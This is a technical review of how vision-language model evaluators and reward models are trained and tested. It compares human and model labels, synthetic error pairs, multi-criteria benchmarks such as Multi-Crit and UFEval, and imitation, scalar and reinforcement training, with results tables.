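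Gemini still wrote the reasons, but a written judgement was kept only if it chose the same clip as the annotator and scored that clip higher on every dimension the annotator had cited. Only 4,436 judgements met these conditions and passed a formatting check. The filter keeps bad explanations out of the training data, but it also discards pairs on which Gemini disagreed with people, and human labels may add the most on those pairs.

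People can write the reasons instead, though their notes tend to be short. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by measuring how often an evaluator ranked every pair of answers to a question correctly. It did so about 50% of the time when trained on preferences alone. Adding the annotators' reasons improved that figure by 5%, and having GPT-4o expand those reasons, with instructions to add nothing speculative, improved it by 17%. The evaluator reached about 90% when given the human reasons at test time, so it could usually rank the answers once it had a correct critique. The test had only 170 pairs, from the same collection as the training data.

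*RoboJudge* (2026) averages three models' scores for a generated robot video to produce a draft label. A person corrects it and writes a short note on the visual evidence, which GPT-5.5 turns into a full explanation. This saves labour, but annotators may accept a plausible draft score that they would not have given themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), on text reward models, gives its labelling models nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, plus up to eight labelled examples.

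None of these projects trained the same evaluator twice on the same answers, once with human labels and once with model labels. Zhang and colleagues report that their evaluator beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on their own benchmark, while LLaVA-Critic did much worse than GPT-4o. They suspect LLaVA-Critic had overfitted to conversations and everyday photographs. But their own evaluator was trained on data from the same annotators and sources as the benchmark, which gave it an advantage regardless of who supplied the labels.

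An evaluator can also improve without either kind of label. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, a VLM inserts errors into its own long answers, as the previous section described. It answers short-answer questions 16 times each, and the most common answer counts as correct if at least five attempts agree. The model then judges the resulting pairs, and the developers train it on the judgements that pick the intended answer in both orders of presentation. After four rounds, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench, another test on pairs of answers, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o.

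Training on majority answers worked better than training on known correct ones, by 8.6% on reasoning and 9.5% on short questions about images. One reason is that the model gave the intended judgment on more of those pairs, so it had more training examples. With equal numbers of examples, a smaller advantage remained.

Accuracy on safety, however, barely rose, from 31.7% to 32.9%, because the training data contained no harmful or biased answers. Accuracy on captions for a more varied set of photographs fell from 58% to 52%. Extra rounds of training on the same kinds of images and questions did not make up for the kinds that were missing.

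### Natural and inserted errors

Labelling takes almost no effort when the errors are inserted deliberately. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used simple text edits, such as changing "red fence" to "blue fence". Their program built 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. They trained only a small scoring layer, which takes the internal activity of a frozen Qwen3-VL model as input.

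Training on 15,000 pairs with edited captions led to accuracy 3 to 4 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench than training on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, an established set with model-written labels. The advantage may be specific to this set-up, because accuracy rose by 11 points when Li and colleagues trained the whole model on the RLAIF-V pairs. Using four times as many edited captions changed the result by at most 1.4 points.

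The bad answer in a training pair has to differ from the good one in the quality being judged, and in as little else as possible. When Li and colleagues used captions of other images as the bad answers, the evaluator reached 99% on its training pairs but did worse than the untrained model on the benchmark, because it had learned to recognise length and style. When they used human captions as the good answers and a VLM's captions of the same images as the bad ones, the evaluator scored 36%, below chance, and tended to choose captions with more invented objects. Making the bad answer by changing one word of the good one keeps the author, style and length the same, so the evaluator can't use them to tell the two apart.

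Even careful edits can leave a pattern. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) cites several studies in which reward models learned to tell edited answers from originals and did poorly on other data. The model's developers instead used questions with known answers, generated several responses to each, and had VLMs check which were correct. The resulting pairs contain natural mistakes, but this method needs questions with a definite answer.

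Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prefer Reliably*, combined natural and inserted errors. They trained evaluators to choose the better description of the emotions in a video, using 1,618 pairs with human labels. They then added 2,908 pairs in which a description named the wrong emotion or intensity, made a claim that the video contradicts, or omitted a piece of evidence. A language model planned each edit, and a program applied it to only one phrase.

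Training on inserted errors helped evaluators find more inserted errors, but it helped little with the descriptions that models actually produce. The added pairs raised scores on held-out inserted errors by 4 to 17 points for the three models tested. On the official test sets, which use natural descriptions, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.2. One model had gained 13 points on the human-labelled validation set, but that gain disappeared on the official tests.

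Li and colleagues found a related trade-off with natural errors. They generated 16 answers to each prompt with the VLM whose answers they wanted to improve, checked them with simple programs, and trained an evaluator on 3,462 pairs of correct and wrong answers. When this evaluator chose the best of 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower than in the VLM's default captions. The evaluators trained on edited captions brought no such improvement, although two of them scored higher on VL-RewardBench (66.9% and 68.2%, compared with 61.5%). The result suggests that an evaluator should be trained on mistakes from the models it will grade. It does not show that the captions became more accurate in other ways, because the researchers used the same measure of absent objects to label the training captions and to test the evaluator.

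### Hard comparisons

Most of LLaVA-Critic's model-labelled pairs are fairly easy. Xiong and colleagues selected pairs whose average scores differed by more than 0.6 and added exact ties, which left out pairs in which one answer is only slightly better. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on difficult pairs. It introduces M-JudgeBench, a test, and Judge-MCTS, a method of generating training pairs.

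M-JudgeBench has 3,712 pairs, most with a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Its ten subtasks fall into three groups. The table shows accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL 8B without evaluator training, and UnifiedReward, a trained evaluator. Guessing would give 50%.

| Subtask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL 8B | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct against wrong, similar length** | | | |
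| Short chains, same model | 74% | 58% | 56% |
| Short chains, different models | 87% | 81% | 64% |
| Long chains, same model | 70% | 59% | 51% |
| Long chains, different models | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| **Correct against wrong, different length** | | | |
| Bare correct answer, wrong chain | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| Short correct chain, long wrong chain | 61% | 65% | 53% |
| Long correct chain, short wrong chain | 74% | 52% | 50% |
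| **Both final answers correct, one chain flawed** | | | |
| Misreading of the image | 99% | 90% | 83% |
| Faulty logic | 97% | 95% | 87% |
| Slip, such as a misspelling or swapped digits | 92% | 77% | 77% |

Pairs of answers from the same model were harder to judge because style did not help identify the right answer. UnifiedReward did worse on most subtasks than Qwen3-VL, which had not been trained as an evaluator. This fits the earlier evidence that a newer backbone can matter more than evaluator training.

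The very low scores for bare answers suggest a strong bias towards length, but the difficulty of the questions could also explain them. Chen and colleagues built these pairs from questions that all their answering models had got wrong. An evaluator that also cannot solve the question has no way to confirm a bare answer, while the wrong chain of reasoning at least offers an argument.

Some of the flawed chains are easier to detect than they appear. In one example about a family tree, the edit changes an affected daughter into a son, but the later analysis still calls that person female. An evaluator could reject the answer for contradicting itself, without looking at the image.

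Judge-MCTS generates its training pairs with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of steps. The question is the root of the tree, and each branch adds a reasoning step, such as reading a value from a chart or applying a formula. The search decides which branches to extend by estimating how likely each partial solution is to lead to a correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL 7B generates the steps, and Seed1.6-VL, a stronger model, guides the selection.

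Chen and colleagues keep both good and bad paths and sort them into short correct, short wrong, long correct and long wrong. They then make four kinds of pairs, always with the correct chain as the preferred one:

- short correct and short wrong
- long correct and long wrong
- short correct and long wrong
- long correct and short wrong

If the last two kinds are equally common, an evaluator cannot do well by always choosing the longer or the shorter chain. It also can't rely on differences in style between models, because one model writes all the chains.

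The researchers added 13,000 of these pairs to about 142,000 from public datasets and called the resulting evaluators M-Judger. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL 8B. For the last row, they trained the model on the public pairs and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, on the tree-search pairs and 16,000 public pairs.

| Training | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | M-JudgeBench | M-JudgeBench, different lengths |
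|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 65.7% | 50.8% | 24.7% |
| Public pairs | 77.2% | 65.4% | 53.5% | 26.2% |
| Public and tree-search pairs | 76.8% | 65.7% | 57.5% | 34.2% |
| Public pairs, then reinforcement learning | 80.8% | 65.5% | 62.4% | 44.5% |

The tree-search pairs made up only about 8% of the training data, but they raised accuracy on M-JudgeBench by 4 to 12 points for all six backbones. For Qwen3-VL 8B, about 3.5 of the 4 points came from benchmark pairs whose answers differed in length. Even after reinforcement learning, accuracy on those pairs was below the 50% expected from guessing, so the tree-search data had reduced the preference for longer wrong answers but not removed it.

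On Multimodal RewardBench, the tree-search pairs changed accuracy by less than a point for every backbone, so they mostly help with the weakness they target. Chen and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on public pairs alone, so the last row does not show how much of its gain came from the tree-search data.

### What a new dataset should contain

A new dataset should start with ordinary answers from the kinds of models that the evaluator will grade. Several answers to each question, including more than one from the same model, would provide close comparisons that the evaluator can't judge by style. The questions and images should cover every area in which people will use the evaluator, because neither LLaVA-Critic's conversations nor the self-training pairs prepared an evaluator well for areas they left out. Once the data covers the main areas, a stronger backbone is likely to help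 more than another 50,000 similar samples.

The best source of labels depends on the question. Known correct answers are enough for many short questions. For the rest, developers could have people label a few hundred pairs of each kind and check how often a model agrees with them. If agreement is high, the model can label the remaining pairs. If agreement is near 60%, as in VA-Judger's test, people should label the remaining pairs and briefly note their reasons, which a model can then expand. Pairs should stay in the dataset even if the model and the annotator disagree on them, and a person should write the explanation if necessary.

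Examples with inserted errors are useful for correcting specific weaknesses in an evaluator, and a few thousand may be enough. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge via Perceptual Perturbation* (2026), for example, uses only 3,000 pairs to train evaluators to notice errors of perception. The edits should preserve style and length, and where lengths differ, the correct answer should be the shorter one about half the time. The dataset should include both individually scored responses and pairs of responses to compare, with some ties.

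Developers also need to set aside natural answers with human labels for testing. Li and colleagues trained two evaluators on different halves of their edited captions, and the two scored 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench's questions about invented details, one scored 72.0% and the other 78.4%, but the lower scorer led by 6.6 points on reasoning. A developer who checked only Multimodal RewardBench would have had little reason to prefer either evaluator.

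## Does practice on some criteria carry over to new ones?

No dataset can contain every criterion that users will think of. Developers who train an evaluator on many criteria assume that criteria overlap enough for practice on some to help with the rest. For example, an evaluator that has learned to recognise a creative story may have learned much of what makes a story engaging. Prometheus-Vision, which was trained on 15,000 rubrics, relies on this assumption. Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested it in *UFEval* by leaving some criteria out of training. The version presented at the ICLR conference, *FRABench and UFEval* (2026), also argues that learning to judge several kinds of visual task together helps with each of them.

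### A tree of 112 criteria

Hong and colleagues searched the research literature for the criteria people use to judge 28 kinds of task. The tasks fall into four groups: writing text, understanding images, generating images, and producing text and images together. The researchers arranged 112 criteria in a tree with overall quality at its root. One main branch holds universal criteria, such as fluency for any text or fidelity for any image, and the other holds criteria for particular tasks, such as how engaging a story is.

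The FRABench dataset has 60,400 pairs of answers and 325,000 labels, because most pairs are labeled on several criteria. Each label records which answer is better on one criterion, or that the two tie. People supplied the labels for only three criteria, all for generated images. GPT-4o supplied the rest and wrote the explanations.

The researchers trained Qwen2-VL 7B on 255,400 of these labels, which cover 18 kinds of task and 57 criteria, and called the resulting evaluator UFEval. They held out the other ten kinds of task for testing, along with 27 task-specific criteria. Three annotators with master's degrees labelled part of the test set. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with them on the new criteria. A tie is one of three possible verdicts, so random guessing would agree about 33% of the time.

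| Evaluator | Text | Image understanding | Image generation | Text with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFEval 7B | 78.3% | 80.9% | 66.1% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 82.1% | 74.2% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, untrained as an evaluator | 77.3% | 75.3% | 53.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, untrained as an evaluator | 49.1% | 65.9% | 46.0% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | – | 76.2% | – | – |

UFEval came within 1.2 points of its teacher on image understanding and 8.1 points on image generation. It also did about as well on new criteria as on universal ones in the same new tasks, where it scored 79.0% for text, 83.0% for image understanding, 62.1% for image generation and 80.5% for text with images. (The second and fourth figures are averages of the results for single criteria, because the paper's main table repeats the new-criteria figures in their place.)

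UFEval scores 15 to 46 points higher than its untrained backbone, but much of that gain may have little to do with criteria. When Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the backbone's verdict stayed the same in only 20% to 47% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 76% to 90% for UFEval. Training had taught UFEval to compare two answers consistently, which helps with any criterion.

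The untrained 72-billion-parameter model is a fairer comparison, because it was already nearly as consistent as UFEval. UFEval is a tenth of the size but beat it by 1 point on text and by 6 to 12 points on the other tasks. LLaVA-Critic scored 76.2% after training on data with only seven sets of grading instructions, which suggests that an evaluator can handle new criteria reasonably well without practising dozens of others. Its backbone differs from UFEval's, however, so the 4.7-point gap between them is only a loose estimate of what the extra criteria add.

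Some of the new criteria closely resemble ones UFEval was trained on. It was trained to judge the coverage of summaries before being tested on the coverage of titles, and the accuracy of answers before being tested on their correctness. Hong and colleagues checked that the old and new criteria were distinct by measuring the word overlap between their definitions, but this method misses definitions that express the same idea in different words, as it did for Prometheus-Vision's rubrics.

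On both of those criteria, UFEval agreed with people exactly as often as GPT-4o did. It fell furthest behind on the precision of data analysis, where it agreed with people 72.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-4o. Training on other criteria probably helps little there, because the evaluator has to check the figures. The pattern has exceptions. UFEval had been trained to judge how engaging a story is, yet it trailed GPT-4o by 7.5 points on how engaging a question is. Each result comes from only about 40 labelled pairs.

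### Training on several tasks together

Hong and colleagues tested the second claim by training the same backbone on image understanding alone and then adding other groups of tasks. The table gives accuracy on three outside tests of image understanding, excluding pairs that people called a tie.

| Training data | Labels | WildVision | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.6% | 44.6% | 56.8% |
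| Image understanding | 99,000 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 57.2% |
| Image understanding, text with images | 179,000 | 65.2% | 64.8% | 58.0% |
| Image understanding, image generation | 152,000 | 67.9% | 66.8% | 58.1% |
| All four groups | 255,000 | 68.6% | 67.0% | 58.4% |

Practice at judging generated images improved the judging of answers about images by nearly 8 points on the first two tests. Adding image understanding to training on image generation also improved the judging of generated images, raising accuracy on the GenAI-Bench test from 59.4% to 64.5%.

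Every added group increased the total number of labels. That increase can't fully explain the gains, because image generation helped more than text with images did while adding fewer labels. But these runs compare kinds of task, so they don't show what the number of criteria contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to train one evaluator on a few criteria and another on many, using the same pairs and the same number of labels.

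On VL-RewardBench, all this training raised the average by only 1.6 points. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 71.1% on reasoning and from 45.1% to 46.4% on general questions. Accuracy on hallucination, where one of two answers mentions something not in the image, fell from 62.8% to 57.7%. This drop appeared as soon as the model trained on image understanding, and training on the other tasks did not reverse it.

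The result is worse for a larger evaluator that Hong and colleagues trained on the same data. Its backbone, Qwen2-VL 72B, averaged 65.6% on VL-RewardBench before the training and 59.3% afterwards. Its accuracy on hallucination fell from 75.4% to 61.6%. GPT-4o, which supplied most of the training labels, scored 81.4% on hallucination, so a weak teacher does not explain this drop.

The hallucination questions also tested transfer. The prompt used a criterion called "factual contradiction", which was not in the training data. The training data did include a similar criterion, "context inconsistency", which covers answers that contradict the image or describe details that don't exist. If overlapping definitions were enough for transfer, "factual contradiction" should have been one of the easiest criteria to pick up. UFEval may have learned how GPT-4o phrases a verdict about invented details without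 learning to find them.

### When criteria conflict

Overlap also makes it hard to tell whether an evaluator is using the criterion in its prompt. If one answer is better in most respects, an evaluator can choose it every time and still score well.

LLaVA-Critic's results in the UFEval experiments suggest that this happens. Its accuracy was 76.2% on the new criteria for image understanding but only 26.0% on gender bias. The answers in the gender-bias test were about what a robot should do next, and few can have involved gender, so the correct verdict was probably almost always a tie. An evaluator that picked the better answer would get nearly all of these wrong. UFEval, which was trained to judge gender bias in ordinary text, scored 95.0%.

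Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, built a benchmark around pairs in which each answer wins on something. (Its first author also led the work on LLaVA-Critic.) They collected answers from 11 models and formed 3,538 pairs, some from two models and some from two dissimilar attempts by one model. They then removed three kinds of pair:

- pairs whose answers differed greatly in length
- pairs of answers to a reasoning question in which only one reached the correct result, since that would settle the matter
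- pairs on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed about which answer was better overall

That left 707 pairs. Nine doctoral students spent 289 hours judging them on one criterion at a time, with three students for each pair. For open-ended questions, the criteria were completeness, visual detail, freedom from invented facts, expressiveness and clarity. For reasoning, they were use of the image, logic, freedom from invented facts, exploration of alternatives and efficiency. The researchers kept a verdict only if all three students agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. They favoured pairs with a conflict, meaning that people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. The final benchmark has 425 pairs and 1,425 verdicts, and 315 of the pairs have a conflict.

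Suppose a user shows a VLM a photograph of a kitchen and asks what needs repairing. Answer A vividly describes a loose cupboard door, a cracked tile, a dripping tap and a broken window, but the window is fine. Answer B plainly lists the door and the tile. Two imaginary evaluators, Steady and Mixed, judge the pair on four criteria:

| Criterion | People | Steady | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A | A | A |
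| Visual detail | A | A | B |
| Expressiveness | A | A | A |
| Freedom from invented facts | B | A | B |

Both evaluators are right on three of the four criteria. If people also prefer A overall, Steady will get a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark with one label per pair. But it would give the same verdicts if the prompt contained no criterion, so it would be useless to someone looking for invented repairs.

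Xiong and colleagues use three measures to expose the difference:

- *Pluralistic accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the evaluator is right about every criterion. Steady and Mixed both fail on this pair.
- *Trade-off sensitivity* is the share of conflicting pairs on which the evaluator gives different verdicts for at least two criteria that people also decided differently. Mixed passes and Steady fails.
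- *Conflict matching rate* takes every two criteria on which people preferred different answers and counts how often the evaluator gets both right. The kitchen pair has three such combinations, each made up of invented facts and one other criterion. Mixed gets two of the three right and Steady gets none.

The table shows these measures for some of the 25 models tested, along with the average accuracy on single criteria. In each cell, the first figure is for open-ended questions and the second for reasoning. UnifiedReward and R1-Reward are trained evaluators built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and LLaVA-Critic is built on LLaVA-OneVision 7B.

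| Model | Single criteria | Every criterion right | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflict matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 / 80.9% | 32.8 / 53.2% | 64.6 / 83.5% | 43.1 / 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 / 69.8% | 31.4 / 41.3% | 66.0 / 84.4% | 44.9 / 55.2% |
| InternVL3.5 38B (open) | 65.1 / 69.8% | 30.4 / 37.3% | 64.1 / 75.2% | 33.7 / 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (open) | 54.4 / 55.3% | 9.4 / 16.7% | 36.1 / 66.1% | 17.3 / 25.6% |
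| UnifiedReward 7B | 55.2 / 59.5% | 18.1 / 11.9% | 16.5 / 22.0% | 8.4 / 13.2% |
| R1-Reward 7B | 55.8 / 54.5% | 17.7 / 19.1% | 45.6 / 62.4% | 20.4 / 24.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B (open) | 50.6 / 44.7% | 11.5 / 9.5% | 37.9 / 51.4% | 12.8 / 17.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 45.7 / 47.2% | 11.7 / 13.5% | 43.2 / 50.5% | 14.2 / 22.4% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced the best of them. Three of the proprietary models also helped select the pairs, and every pair on which those three agreed was removed. This may have made the test harder for them than for the others.

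UnifiedReward resembles Steady. It was about 4 points more accurate than its backbone on single reasoning criteria, but its conflict matching rate was about half the backbone's. On 78% of the conflicting reasoning pairs, it chose the same answer for every criterion on which people had preferred one answer.

The backbone probably varied its verdicts without following the criteria very well, and training then made them uniform. The results therefore don't show that training destroyed an ability to follow criteria. Tossing a coin for each criterion would give a conflict matching rate of 25%, almost exactly the backbone's rate on reasoning. Coin tosses would also score at least 50% on trade-off sensitivity, and more on pairs with more than two criteria, because the verdicts would vary at random.

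Pluralistic accuracy can also mislead. UnifiedReward's pluralistic accuracy on open-ended questions rose from 9.4% to 18.1% while its conflict matching fell. This happened because 93 of the 299 open-ended pairs have no conflict. An evaluator that ignored the criteria but always picked the right winner on those 93 would score 31%, nearly as high as o4-mini. Conflict matching is the safest of the three measures because an evaluator that ignores the criterion scores zero.

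By that measure, all four trained evaluators in the study did worse than random guessing on both kinds of question. The untrained InternVL3 8B reached 30.3% and 39.5%, so small size is not the reason. Xiong and colleagues attribute the poor results to training on overall preferences with only a few prompt templates. Such training did help with one criterion, the use of evidence from the image, where R1-Reward scored 9 points higher than its backbone on open-ended questions and 11 points higher on reasoning.

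Multi-Crit's 25 models did not include UFEval or Prometheus-Vision, so it does not show whether training on many criteria avoids the problem. UFEval's tests don't show this either, because they report accuracy one criterion at a time. FRABench has labels for several criteria on the same pair, so researchers could calculate conflict matching from it.

### Criteria in the user's own words

A dataset can force an evaluator to use the criterion by making the winner depend on it. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) took existing pairs of answers and had GPT-4o write a preference in ordinary language that favoured one of them. For the kitchen pair, the preference might be "I want a short list I can give to a plumber" or "I want to know everything that could be wrong". Since the preference can favour either answer, an evaluator cannot find the winner by looking for the better answer in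 general. Three smaller models checked that each preference supported its label.

This produced 69,000 pairs, which Jin and colleagues added to 248,000 with ordinary preferences. They trained a reward model on the combined set and tested it on 3,725 pairs of texts, images, videos, sounds and 3D objects. For the test, people both wrote the criteria and chose the winners, which even doctoral students found difficult. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

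The reward model chose the right answer in 73.7% of cases without ties and 65.4% with them, about 20 points above its backbone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the general models tested, scored 66.5% with ties. Jin and colleagues say the written preferences make the reward model adjust its scores to what the user asks for. The headline accuracies count each criterion separately, so they don't measure how often the model gets both verdicts right when two criteria favour different answers.

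### Combining the scores

Many users want one overall score. Oi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) propose HarmonicEval in *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models*. The method needs no training. It scores five criteria (correctness, completeness, clarity, fluency and conciseness) in separate prompts, then combines the results into an overall score.

For each criterion *c*, the evaluator assigns a probability P(r) to every score *r* from 1 to 5. HarmonicEval takes the average score, s = Σ r × P(r), and the spread around it, σ = √[Σ (r − s)² × P(r)]. A small spread means that the evaluator is confident. The overall score is a weighted average in which confident scores count for more:

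w_c ∝ σ_c^(−2(1−γ)/γ)

The setting γ controls how much confidence affects a criterion's weight. At γ = 1, all criteria have equal weight. At γ = 0.5, weights are proportional to 1/σ^2, where σ is the spread. Oi and colleagues use γ = 0.75, which makes weights proportional to 1/σ^(2/3).

The HarmonicEval paper reports 18,000 human ratings of VLM answers on the five criteria. People also picked the best of three answers to each question. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, HarmonicEval picked the same answer as people 73.4% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a simple average of the five scores and 72.0% for a single prompt that listed all five criteria and asked for one score. The test covered only 100 questions for each of four tasks, so these differences amount to a few questions, and HarmonicEval costs five times as much as the single prompt.

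Separate prompts have a clearer benefit for the individual scores. On questions about images, another method's single overall score from GPT-4o correlated with human ratings of correctness about as well as HarmonicEval's correctness score did, with Kendall's tau of about 0.55 and 0.54. For conciseness, the overall score reached 0.23, compared with 0.44 for HarmonicEval's conciseness score. Asking about correctness separately adds little because it overlaps so much with overall quality. Conciseness overlaps less, since a bad answer can still be concise.

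Weighting by confidence can favor the criterion that is easiest to judge over the one that matters most. Suppose a caption is fluent but mostly false. The evaluator gives it nearly 5 for fluency with a spread of 0.125, and 2 for correctness with a spread of 1. At γ = 0.75, fluency gets four times the weight of correctness, and the combined score is about 4.4 instead of the simple average of 3.5. A user who cares most about correctness would do better to set the weights by hand.

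## Should an evaluator learn by imitation, by scoring alone or by reinforcement?

Developers can train an evaluator on labelled answers in three ways. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a teacher's written judgement. In scalar scoring, it learns to output a single number. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasoning and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label. Prometheus-Vision, LLaVA-Critic and UFEval learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning has generally produced more accurate evaluators from the same labels. The main advantage of scalar scoring is that it takes little compute.

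### The three objectives

Imitation uses the same objective as ordinary language-model training. The input *x* contains the image, the question, the answer or answers, and the grading instructions. The teacher's judgement *y* is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the next token, y_<t is everything before it, and the logarithm is natural. If the evaluator gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. Every token counts equally, so in a 100-token judgement that ends with a score, the score is only one term in 100. An evaluator can lower its loss a good deal just by learning the teacher's phrasing.

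A scalar evaluator writes nothing. Developers replace the backbone's final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with a small network called a reward head. It turns the model's internal activity into a number, *r*. For each pair of answers, training minimises

L = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the gap between the scores into a probability that the preferred answer is better. In the kitchen photograph example, people might prefer the plain, accurate list to the vivid one with an invented broken window. If the evaluator scores the plain list 1.2 and the vivid one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, σ is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With the scores reversed, the gap is −0.8, σ is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. Training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, and the adjustment is about twice as strong in the second case.

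The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged, so a score of 1.2 has no fixed meaning, unlike a 4 out of 5 under a rubric.

In reinforcement learning, a program compares the evaluator's verdict with the label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, use this reward:

R = 0.9 × (1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0)

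Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model judge the same pair several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model makes 20 attempts, all in the right format, and 12 match the label. Those 12 get 1.0 each and the other eight get 0.1, for an average of 0.64. Training then makes the 12 more likely and the other eight less likely. If all 20 attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that pair.

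### Scalar scoring

In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned a 7-billion-parameter VLM into a scalar evaluator. They left its image encoder unchanged and trained the language model and reward head on pairs of answers about text, images and video. In the pairs they newly collected, the preferred answer came from the VLM's original training data, and the worse one was the VLM's own attempt, which GPT-4o or a checking program had rejected. An evaluator trained on such pairs can learn to recognise an answer's source instead of its quality, a risk that Li and colleagues found with human and model captions.

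Zang and colleagues also dropped pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer. Without this filter, a chat model trained on the scores wrote answers about a third longer.

On VL-RewardBench, the scalar evaluator averaged 70.0% across three categories of question, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o. When every question counted equally, both scored 65.8%. The scalar evaluator's advantage came entirely from general questions, where it scored 84.7% and GPT-4o scored 49.1%. GPT-4o did better on questions about invented details and reasoning. Zang and colleagues explain that earlier evaluators often called the pairs of answers to general questions a tie, whereas two scalar scores are almost never equal, so part of the advantage comes from the output format.

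Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the training methods more directly in *BaseReward*, using the same 200,000 or so pairs for each. The table shows accuracy, which for VL-RewardBench is averaged over categories.

| Evaluator | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 64.5% | 75.6% |
| Written critique, then scalar score | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| Imitation, verdict only | 69.3% | 73.1% |
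| Imitation, reasoning and verdict | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement (R1-Reward) | 82.2% | 71.4% |

Neither scalar scoring nor reinforcement scored higher on both benchmarks. Reinforcement had its largest leads over scalar scoring in safety (99.6% against 42.9%) and code (79.6% against 49.3%). The safety gap was mostly due to training data, since a scalar evaluator trained on 65,000 text-only pairs from the Tulu-3 dataset reached 94.7%. None of the datasets the researchers tried improved code scores much.

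They then looked for the best design for a scalar evaluator. A reward head with two layers and a non-linear function between them scored 76.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 71.2% for one layer, 71.4% for three, 69.1% for four and 73.5% for five. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the differences are due to chance. Adding a penalty to keep the scores centred on zero lowered accuracy, and adjusting scores for length did not help. Moving from a 7- to a 32-billion-parameter backbone added 3 points on VL-RewardBench but none on the MM-RLHF test.

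The choice of data made a much bigger difference. Evaluators trained on a single dataset ranged from 36% to 79% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, depending on the dataset. An evaluator trained on the text-only Tulu-3 pairs scored 70.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, about the same as one trained on two million pairs with images (69.8%). But on VL-RewardBench's questions about invented details, the Tulu-3 evaluator scored 60.4%, compared with 95.5% for the one trained with images.

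The final BaseReward, trained on 2.8 million pairs, scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, about 10 points above R1-Reward. BaseReward had 14 times as much training data, so this lead does not show that scalar scoring is the better method. According to the paper's abstract, BaseReward also set a new record on Multimodal RewardBench, but in the paper's results it scored 72.8% there and R1-Reward scored 82.2%. On the benchmark's code questions, BaseReward scored 50.3%, no better than guessing.

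### Reinforcement learning

For LLaVA-Critic-R1, Wang and colleagues took the 40,000 pairs from LLaVA-Critic and removed GPT-4o's explanations and the five evaluation dimensions in the prompt. Each example then had an image, a question, two answers and a label naming the better answer or a tie. They call this data verifiable because a program can check a verdict against the label, though the label can be wrong. Most of the labels came from GPT-4V, so the evaluator still learns a teacher model's preferences, though not its reasoning.

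The researchers also trained the same backbone, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, in other ways:

| Training | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| None, but prompted to reason first | 52.1% | 71.8% |
| Reinforcement, rewarding only the format | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Imitation on the 40,000 pairs | 51.9% | 72.1% |
| Imitation on all of LLaVA-Critic's data | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| The same imitation, then reinforcement | 57.9% | 77.0% |
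| Reinforcement alone (LLaVA-Critic-R1) | 61.5% | 74.7% |

Reinforcement raised the VL-RewardBench score by 10.8 points, while imitation on the same pairs raised it by 1.2. Rewarding only the format raised it by 4.9 points, so part of the improvement came from practice at reasoning before giving a verdict. The results in the last two rows conflict on whether imitation is a useful first step, but the difference on the MM-RLHF test is only four of its 170 pairs.

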